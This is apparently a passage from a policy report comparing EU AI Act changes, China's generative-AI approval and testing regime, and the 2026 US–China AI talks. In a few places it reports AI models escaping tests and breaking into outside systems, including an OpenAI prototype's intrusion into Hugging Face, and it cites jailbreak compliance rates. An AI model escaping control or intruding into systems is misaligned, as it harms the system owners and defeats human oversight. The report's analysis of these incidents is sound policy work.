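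The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. It now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and companies may still rely on a code it finds adequate. The change makes the Code slightly weaker as law but probably matters little in practice, because the Commission can still fine a company for breaking the underlying duties.

Other changes strengthened the AI Office. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. For those systems it can inspect offices in the EU and impose daily penalties on companies that obstruct it. Draft rules from October would restart the five-year time limit for fines whenever the AI Office took one of six investigative steps, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart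 5-year fining clock*).

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and violations can bring fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A general chatbot can fall under the ban if such images are a foreseeable result and the developer has not taken adequate precautions.

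### Why Europe postponed part of the law

The Omnibus justifies the 16-month delay of the high-risk rules by saying that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. Without standards, a maker of medical software has no agreed way to show that it complies. This was a real problem, but the general-purpose rules had no finished standard either, and experts wrote the Code of Practice in about nine months to fill the gap. Governments could have tried something similar for high-risk uses, so the missing standards explain why there was a delay better than why it was 16 months long.

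The economic argument had been building since September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered *The Future of European Competitiveness* to the Commission. He noted that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. He praised the AI Act's aims but warned that its complexity could hold back European AI developers. A year later, he called for pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood, though he thought the rules already in force, including the Code, had caused few difficulties.

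In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year halt to both the high-risk rules and the general-purpose rules. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. The general-purpose duties began on schedule a month later, and Mistral signed the Code. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules after all.

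Member states with their own AI companies, such as France with Mistral and Germany with Aleph Alpha, had objected earlier. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the models behind chatbots and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise put light duties on most models and heavier ones on the largest, which were mostly American. In November 2025, the day before the Commission made its proposal, France and Germany supported a 12-month delay of the high-risk rules.

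The United States also applied pressure. Vice President Vance criticized European regulation in Paris in February 2025, and the American mission to the EU objected to the draft Code in a letter to the Commission that spring. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission insisted that its laws were not negotiable in trade talks, and outsiders cannot tell how much the threats affected its proposal. If Washington had dictated the result, though, one would expect relief for American frontier developers, but the delayed rules mattered at least as much to European manufacturers, banks and employers.

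The proposal's timing suggests another reason. The European Commission noted in the proposal that the duties on general-purpose models already applied, while most high-risk rules did not. Postponing a rule that has not started is easier than suspending one that companies have already spent money to follow. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* observed during the negotiations that the proposed delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

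Fear of falling behind therefore weakened European regulation even without a military contest. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes. A settlement between Washington and Beijing would not remove this fear, and might increase it if American and Chinese companies then competed harder for European customers. In the state game, a government can value its lead for jobs and investment as well as weapons.

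The same case also counts against the China argument. The EU was behind in AI and worried about it, but it still put binding duties on the most capable models and kept them on schedule while it relaxed other rules. However, the EU had less to lose from restraint than the United States would, because most of the companies that bore the heaviest duties were foreign. The United States had a similar advantage when it banned overland supersonic flight in 1973. Europe was most reluctant to regulate when the burden would fall on its own companies, as in 2023 and 2025.

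### How much it changes companies abroad

The Act covers any model offered in the EU, so a developer can avoid it only by staying out of that market. Some companies have held products back. Meta's license for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in 2024, barred people and companies based in the EU from using them. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, mainly disputes over personal data. But most frontier developers sell their models in the EU, which has about 450 million people.

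The fines are much larger than California's. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. But a developer could still profit after paying the full fine if it expected an early release to raise its profits by more than 3% of turnover. If the EU accounted for a fifth of the same company's sales, exclusion from that market for a year would cost it up to €4 billion in revenue, nearly seven times the fine. The power to restrict a model is therefore probably the stronger deterrent, if companies believe that the Commission would use it. Officials have a reason to hesitate, because a restriction would also hurt European businesses that relied on the model.

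Because of the Act, companies now notify and report to a foreign regulator, answer its questions and write summaries that many of them might not otherwise have written. A developer usually tests a model and builds its safeguards once for all countries, so European duties can protect Americans too. It is less clear whether these duties lead companies to do more safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026, after the Commission had asked about such access, but both had also publicly promised this in September for their own reasons.

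The Act does not limit how fast a company improves its models. A developer can keep training a successor while it notifies the Commission and completes its evaluations. The Commission did not adopt the rules to slow development. In Gan's model, safety duties alone removed less than a third of the risk.

Control over market access also gives the EU little power over accidents that start elsewhere. If a model in an American laboratory breaks out of a test, it can attack a computer in Paris even if no one sells it in Europe. According to the open letter of November, this has already happened to European systems. The Commission could fine the developer afterwards if the law covers the model, but it could not order an American data center to shut down. That would require action by the American government or an agreement with it. Virkkunen has said that such incidents are often international, and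 the EU is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. EU officials hope that the Democrats' victory in Congress will make Washington more willing to agree.

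## China's approval system for generative AI

In mainland China, a company needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the country's internet, before it offers the public a chatbot or any other generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This requirement contradicts Western claims that China has no AI rules. The European Union, by contrast, lets developers release models without prior approval. The official Chinese term, *bei'an*, means filing something for the record, but the law professor Angela Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a licensing requirement, the first of its kind in the world.

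### Who must file

The CAC built the system in stages. Since March 2022, companies have had to register content-recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion, and in January 2023 the CAC extended this requirement to deepfake tools, according to the law firm Han Kun's 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules. In July 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, the CAC and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15.

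The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilize people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The Measures do not define these phrases, and regulators apply them broadly. In practice, companies face three procedures:

| Procedure | Who needs it | Who reviews it |
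|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of influential algorithms, within ten working days of launch | The CAC's online registry |
| Service filing | Companies that offer the public their own model, or an open model nobody has filed | The CAC's provincial office, then the CAC in Beijing |
| Registration | Companies whose product directly uses a model that another company has filed | The provincial office |

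A company that only lets its employees use a chatbot needs none of these. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a Chinese article on compliance, points out that the boundary between filing and registration is unclear for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. The EU sets a comparable boundary at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, but China has published no number.

The Measures let officials inspect a service and demand explanations of its training data and algorithms. Penalties come mostly from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can warn a company, order it to correct the problem and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

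### Question banks and pass marks

A national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), explains how to carry out the security assessment. It took effect on November 1, 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. Nine are types of discrimination. The rest are mainly commercial wrongs, such as infringing copyright, and violations of personal rights, such as defamation. The main tests are:

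| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
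| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The company draws the risk questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it must update every month. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so it cannot pass by refusing every question about China.

A pass mark of 90% means that 100 of 1,000 answers may contain something prohibited. This is less permissive than it sounds, because the test covers the model's raw output, and the company can filter answers before users see them with a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. A sample of 1,000 measures the pass rate to within about two percentage points. That is far more precise than a result from the ten attempts that Britain's testers gave Claude Mythos Preview on their simulated network, but counting forbidden answers is much easier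 than measuring how dangerous a model is.

The standard is formally a recommendation. Jia Kai, a policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote that the effect of its 2024 forerunner would depend on how regulators and companies used it. The CAC uses the standard to support its filing work, so an applicant that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

### One filing, from application to launch

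Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou has trained its own model and wants to launch a general chatbot. The Guangzhou government's filing guide describes these steps:

1. The start-up notifies the CAC's provincial office and gets a filing form.
2. It tests the model and writes a security assessment report.
3. It submits the form and the report with its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its content filters switched on and one without them.
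4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model itself. If the model fails, the start-up revises it and applies again.
5. The provincial office sends the application to the CAC in Beijing, which repeats both checks. If the CAC turns it down, the start-up has to file again.
6. The CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list.

In step 2, the model might answer 930 of 1,000 risk questions acceptably (93%) and refuse 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), and both results pass. But if it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), it fails. The start-up then has to make the model less cautious without pushing the other two scores below their limits, so it must rerun all three tests.

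The start-up also files its algorithm in the separate registry. If another company later builds a homework app on the chatbot's model, that company registers the app with the provincial office and does not have to submit a security assessment report.

After launch, the start-up must employ people to monitor the service, suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content, and repeat its internal assessment after every important update. When it finds illegal output, it must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the incident to the authorities.

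### Approvals, waiting times and removals

The latest count from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), is from the end of October. Earlier figures come from *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026), *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (ABC Color, 2026) and Mondaq.

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
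|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC approved 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. ABC Color notes that these totals do not show how many models or companies China has, because one company can file several services.

Approval takes about two months on average in Beijing, where officials had approved 216 models by February 2026. The city cut the wait by giving applicants one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The two-month average is the city's own figure, and companies in provinces with less experienced officials may wait longer.

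Refusals are hard to count because the CAC's notices list approvals and changes but not the number of failed applications, and a company that fails can quietly revise its model and reapply.

Examples of removed services are easier to find. In early 2023 the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. That summer, shortly before the Measures took effect, Apple removed about 100 ChatGPT-related apps from its Chinese app store. Apple told developers, in a notice quoted by Han Kun, that the apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. The founder of Alien Chat, a companion chatbot, faced criminal prosecution over pornographic content that the AI generated, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

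Enforcement has since become broader. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that Shanghai's regulator took special action against generative AI companies in late 2025. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign, and failure to file or register was one of its first targets. Mondaq reports that in the first stage officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, a total that includes other offenses. In one case, local officials ordered a company to go through the procedure even though it had only connected its product to a model that was already on file.

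### Labels and human-like services

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Users must be able to see or hear the label in most cases, and the file must carry a hidden label that identifies the provider. Online platforms must check uploads for these labels. A similar duty in the EU began to apply in August 2026.

In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for services that imitate human personalities, such as AI companions. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) explains that providers must manage safety from launch to shutdown and may not pass users' conversations to third parties. According to Chambers, a companion service that reaches a threshold such as one million registered users must undergo a security assessment, and app stores must check compliance before listing it.

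These rules took effect on July 15. As the deadline approached, ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, prepared to disable their human-like custom agents because of the rules, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). By the end of October the CAC had approved at least one human-like service, so the rules do not ban such products outright.

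### What the system leaves alone

The approval system controls which AI products the Chinese public can use and what those products may generate, but it has much less control over how companies develop them. Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

China partly regulates training, because a company that later applies for approval has to show that its training data were lawful and mostly free of prohibited content. But the Measures do not limit computing power, require companies to report large training runs or restrict the use of AI to build better AI. Like the 30-day American review, the two-month wait for approval delays sales more than research.

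The Measures also leave a gap for open models, because they regulate services and do not mention publishing a model's weights for others to download. A Chinese company that runs an unfiled open model for the public must file it, but it is much less clear that a developer must file before publishing the weights.

The filing rules require nothing specific on loss of control. The standard's list of 31 risks doesn't include a model deceiving its developer, escaping from a test or helping someone build a biological weapon, although some dangerous instructions would fall under the general category of content prohibited by law. If OpenAI's research prototype, which broke into Hugging Face, had belonged to a Chinese laboratory, it would have been exempt from filing because nobody was offering it to the public. Ordinary cybersecurity law would still have applied, but mostly after the damage was done.

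Chinese officials do discuss extreme risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025, warns about loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. Legislators also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to the law firm Merits & Tree, the article took effect in January 2026 and commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring, but gives developers no specific duty. The new 2026 rules listed in Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* cover particular applications, such as AI agents and companions.

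One reason for the gap is that Chinese regulators usually wait for a concrete problem. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who helped draft the national standard, defends this practice in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), arguing that China acts when a technology begins to cause real social concern instead of regulating AI in the abstract. This works for deepfakes and companion apps, whose harms appear gradually and in public, but it would work poorly for a danger whose first clear instance might be a catastrophe.

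### Real control or deliberate leniency

On one reading, China shows that a state can bind its AI companies even during intense rivalry with another state. It imposed the approval system in 2023, less than a year after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and applied the rules to leading developers as well as small ones. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the CAC approved it.

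That delay probably hurt Baidu less than it would have hurt an American company, because Baidu's Chinese rivals were waiting too and ChatGPT was not legally available in China. Domestic rules do less harm to a country's companies if its government also keeps out unregulated foreign models, as China's does. The approval system therefore protects the Chinese AI industry as well as regulating it. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* notes that the difficulty of offering foreign models in China increasingly favors local ones.

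Angela Zhang offers the other reading. She argues that the 2023 Measures give the Chinese public little protection and mainly tell companies and local officials that Beijing wants the industry to grow. She calls the approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. She gives several reasons why the government has little appetite for strict rules:

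- It is an investor in AI companies, a supplier of their data and one of their customers, as well as their regulator.
- American chip controls have intensified the rivalry.
- China's economy was weak in 2023, and officials wanted to restore business confidence.
- Harms such as job losses and discrimination did not yet threaten social stability.

Zhang describes control of public debate as the exception to this leniency, and fear of losing that control as the main reason China regulates AI so actively. She also expects leniency to cause harm that may be irreversible by the time leaders see its full extent, according to her summary in the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*.

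The changes between the April 2023 draft and the final Measures support her view. The law firm Zhong Lun compared the two texts and found the final duties more restrained.

| | April draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that can influence or mobilize the public |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to improve accuracy |
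| Training data | Companies guarantee its accuracy and objectivity | Companies take effective steps to improve its quality |
| After prohibited output | Retrain within three months so that it does not recur | Correct the model, with no deadline |
| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own |

The final text also added the explicit exemption for research and internal use, which Han Kun (2023) thought greatly reduced the burden on developers. However, some of these changes corrected demands that no company could have met, such as guaranteeing that a chatbot's answers are true. The deleted fine was small, at most about $14,000, and officials kept the much stronger power to suspend a service. Asia Times warned at the time that people could mistake the softer text for a retreat from strong oversight.

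The industry's growth fits Zhang's account too. Chinese AI companies raised about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 182% of the total for all of 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* counts 55,000 new generative AI companies in the same six months. The rules have not crushed investment, but they may still have held the industry back, because investors were also putting large sums into AI in countries without an approval system.

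Local governments behave more like promoters than censors. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents the city's approved models as an industrial achievement. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek also helped draft the national standard that sets the tests. The American researchers who published an English translation of the standard doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

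The campaign of 2026 and the rules on human-like services seem to fit Zhang's account less well. But she also describes a cycle in which Chinese regulators are lax, then suddenly strict, then lax again, as they were with Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. This theory can explain almost any level of enforcement, so it is hard to disprove. A rule that slowed the training of frontier models would be clearer evidence against it, but China has not adopted one. Beijing has also rejected calls for a slowdown.

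Both readings are right about different parts of the system. China regulates its AI companies strictly on political content and public release, where the government sees a danger to itself, but it hardly limits the speed of their research, where it wants them to succeed. Rivalry with the United States did not prevent the rules on content and release. It may have discouraged limits on research speed, but a weak economy and the state's own investments would also discourage them, and both would remain if the rivalry ended.

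### What another country could copy

American courts would strike down the political part of the test, because requiring developers to prove that their models won't harm the national image is censorship of opinion. Most other democracies would reject such a law too.

The rest of the procedure is easier to separate from what it tests for. An agency could publish pass marks for hacking tests, let developers test themselves first, and then check the results through one account with the safeguards on and another with them off. This would be clearer than the unpublished American framework of 2026. Treating developers separately from companies that only use an approved model would also save a small agency a lot of work. Writing the test questions would be the difficult part, especially for loss of control.

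American courts would require changes even to a neutral version. The Measures set no deadline for a decision and do not oblige the CAC to defend a refusal before a judge. If releasing a model counts as speech, American law requires both. The test of whether a service can influence public opinion would also be a problem, because it is so vague that officials could apply it to almost any product. Liu Tianlong (2025) explains in a law article that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed even in China, and criticizes the filing system's unclear scope and poor disclosure.

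Private investors make the biggest practical difference. Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese regulators cracked down on technology companies much faster than American or European regulators could have, and Zhang notes that this frightened investors away from consumer technology. A Chinese developer that depends on the state for money, data and contracts has strong reasons not to fight its regulator. An American developer can sue, lobby Congress and finance a political campaign, and its investors would expect it to do so if a license threatened their returns. It would probably comply with a clear law, but the government would first have to win the public argument over it.

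## The US–China talks of 2026 as a partial test

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and began to discuss the risks of AI. If fear of China keeps American politicians from regulating AI companies, even a slight easing of the rivalry should have made domestic rules a little easier to pass. The talks are only a partial test of this, because the two governments agreed on very little and kept competing.

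### What the two governments agreed

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Fudan University (2026) credits the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two countries. The practical results were mostly about trade, including planned boards to manage it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* judges that the two governments left advanced chips, AI and export controls out of the bargaining.

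Xi visited the White House on September 24. Late the next day, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House also announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, but did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

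In *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Xi as saying that the two AI powers should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He said they could continue their dialogue on AI and work together against its misuse, and that people must keep control of the technology. Xinhua did not mention an incident channel.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel before the September summit, explained the American aims in a speech on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. He said Americans should "harbor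 no illusions" about their differences with China. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi said that the countries should coordinate more to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (translation from Rediff, 2026). The two sides also agreed to write an action plan for their relationship as a whole. Xinhua reported nothing about military uses of AI.

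Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that the governments did not put this in any written statement after the talks. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought at least some minimal limits on AI would be good, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

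The missing definitions matter even for the military understanding. An officer could count as "involved" in a decision just by approving a machine's recommendation with no time to check it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the limits specify which decisions people must make.

Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". If so, it is weak evidence about whether either government would accept a limit on the AI race, because both can honor it without slowing any developer.

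### What did not soften

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Chinese foreign ministry called this economic coercion, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示*. CNN also reports that the talks took place amid allegations, which Beijing rejects, that Chinese intelligence had targeted the head of Nvidia. The allegations increased American worries about technology leaking to China and may have influenced chip policy more than the summit did.

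Beijing had already rejected a slowdown in September, two days after Amodei called for one. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's development.

This refusal is weaker evidence than it looks because Amodei's plan also included tighter chip controls, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Beijing was rejecting a slowdown that came with measures against China, and it might answer an offer of equal limits differently. But there is little sign that it wants such an offer. According to *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian news report from Vesti.bg, Chinese leaders treat domestic security and international competition as separate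 matters and accept no outside limits on development.

Trump's position moved a little. In a CBS interview broadcast on November 8, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, but he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Lautier's French commentary *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* recalls Trump's order against state AI laws and concludes that he accepts only guardrails that nobody has written yet.

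### Four things "rivalry subsiding" could mean

Someone who says that domestic rules must wait until the rivalry subsides may be waiting for the two governments to talk, to accept limits that each can verify, or to stop caring who leads. They may also be waiting for one country to get so far ahead that it can delay without losing its lead.

The talks of 2026 set no limits on AI companies, so the main fear behind the China argument remains. But talks can correct mistakes about what the other side already does. Trump told CBS that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, although Chinese developers need approval before they offer the public a chatbot. Approval takes about two months in Beijing, twice as long as the voluntary American review. If officials compared their tests, as Bessent expects, Americans might worry less about losing time to a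 review before release. They would still have reason to worry about limits on training, since China has none. So far there is no sign that the talks have corrected Trump's mistake, since CBS broadcast his remark more than six weeks after Xi's visit to Washington.

Limits that each side could verify would help domestic rules most, because each government would have to bind its own companies to keep its promise. The two governments have not agreed on any such limit. Their understanding on military decisions would be very hard to verify, because outsiders cannot see who approves an attack.

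A limit on computing power should be easier to check, but inspectors would have to find the chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published while Trump was in Beijing, cites a press report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asia. It also cites a US criminal case over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Inspectors who counted chips only inside the two countries would miss the data centers in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies might hide smuggled chips. The new American curbs on remote access could reduce Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, but stricter controls also increase demand for smuggled chips.

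### A lead large enough to spend

Anthropic's paper makes the best case that a large American lead would make regulation easier. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying its models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments may hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind".

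A delay matters more when the lead is shorter. Anthropic estimates that American models are now at least several months ahead. If the lead is six months, one 90-day wait would use up about half of it, compared with 12–25% of a lead of one to two years. A legislator who accepts the strongest form of the China argument could therefore reasonably vote for a wait in Anthropic's first scenario for 2028 and against it in the second.

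But even if its lead in AI gives the United States time to slow down, it may not want to. Trump says that the country is "leading in AI by a lot", yet he still resists strict rules. Bessent, asked about the race, said that the country was ahead and "must stay ahead." Both treat the lead as something to protect, and a bigger lead might not change that. Anthropic says that the contest has no finish line, so the leader may never feel safe enough to slow down.

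The measures that would build an American lead could also make that lead less useful. If Washington stopped Chinese developers from copying American models, they would be further behind at first, but an American pause would slow them less. Tighter chip controls also make Beijing less willing to cooperate, at least for now. Anthropic expects the opposite in the long run because it thinks a commanding lead would give Washington leverage to bring Beijing into safety talks. The events of 2026 cannot show whether Anthropic is right, because the American lead was not commanding.

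A lead over China would also leave the race between companies in place. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, the few companies at the frontier are all American, and each would still fear the others. The paper recommends measures on chips, copying and exports but not a domestic safety law, though Amodei has proposed one elsewhere. Anthropic has a commercial interest in measures that weaken its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its estimates of the lead against other estimates.

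If the governments stopped caring who led, the weight *w* in the state game would fall to zero, and the China argument would lose its force. Nothing in 2026 points that way. Trump still says that "whoever wins SI wins", and Beijing sees AI as a way to strengthen its global power. The governments could lose interest in leading if AI turned out to be much less useful than expected, as supersonic airliners did, but then strict rules would matter less too. A severe accident might persuade both governments that AI was a greater threat to them than the other country was. That would make domestic rules easier to adopt, but the accident would probably have done so anyway.

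### Did American policy move with the talks?

If the talks drove domestic policy, moves towards regulation should have followed the summits. The dates don't fit this well.

| 2026 | Between the governments | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump visits Beijing (13–15) | Trump pulls the first draft of his order on model reviews (21) |
| June | | Trump signs the order with a shorter review (2); Commerce restricts Anthropic's models (12) |
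| July | | OpenAI admits its models broke into Hugging Face (21); FRONTIER bill (23) |
| September | Beijing rejects a slowdown (14); Xi visits the White House (24) | Trump calls fear of AI a hoax (14); six companies sign a voluntary accord (29) |
| November | New chip restrictions (16); Shenzhen meeting (19) | Democrats win both chambers (3); Trump's guardrails remark airs (8); revised FRONTIER and SAFE outlines (19) |
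| December | | SAFE draft text (2); MONITOR bill (3) |

Trump pulled the draft order six days after the first summit ended, reportedly because of Chinese competition. At the second summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The outlines of two strong bills appeared on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but legislators had obviously prepared them beforehand.

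Trump's change of tone followed the election more closely than any summit. In Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), Xiao Qian, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that he spoke after the midterms, when Americans were opposing data centers and calling for stronger AI regulation. She thought federal action was not certain to follow. The election also explains the new bills, since most of their sponsors are Democrats who will soon be in the majority.

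The summer's incidents are another plausible cause. Federal work on reviewing models began after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, before any of the summits, and the Hugging Face break-in gave legislators a concrete danger to cite. Incidents may also have encouraged the talks. Before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. If talks and domestic rules had advanced together, the same incidents could have caused both.

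Some legislators want strict rules without waiting for China. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. VOA reports that she was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of such systems.

One remark connects regulation with the summits. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to the Epoch Times report *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). During the same trip, however, he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". A better sign that the talks had influenced domestic regulation would be a Republican legislator who had opposed limits on American companies and now cited Chinese restraint as a reason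 to accept them. So far, China has made no written commitment that such a legislator could cite.

The next Congress may tighten domestic rules while the rivalry gets worse. CNN reports that Democrats also want stronger controls on technology exports. A Democratic majority could pass a safety law and new chip restrictions within months of each other, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that domestic regulation must wait for the rivalry to ease.

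### What would still push companies to race

Investors would keep pressing companies to move fast. Shares in Micron, Intel, AMD and SanDisk fell by up to 7% after the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. These companies make chips and computer hardware, so their shareholders lose money when AI developers build less. Developers may soon face more of this pressure themselves. The Chinese business news site Yicai reported in August that OpenAI planned to list its shares in 2027, and investors could then sell within hours of a pause. The companies and their investors would therefore have a reason to lobby even against a rule that bound every developer.

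Developers in other countries exert less pressure for now, because Trump is probably right that none is close to the United States or China. They would become more dangerous competitors if both countries paused for years. Some of the necessary hardware is already outside the two, in the Southeast Asian data centers. Washington could deny new chips to the countries that host them, but it would be using a tool of interstate rivalry against countries it has no quarrel with.

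Freely downloadable models also give companies a reason to keep improving even when no government is racing, because a developer that charges for access has to offer something clearly better than the best free model. Safety rules are hard to enforce on these models because users can remove the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The competitive pressure may be easing, though. Anthropic says businesses have been slower to adopt China's open models than closed ones, and that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

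Governments also depend on AI for growth. Beijing promotes it as a way to strengthen the economy, and Trump told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A settlement might make the economic motive more important, because a government that could no longer justify supporting AI companies on grounds of national defense would have to cite jobs, investment and share prices instead.
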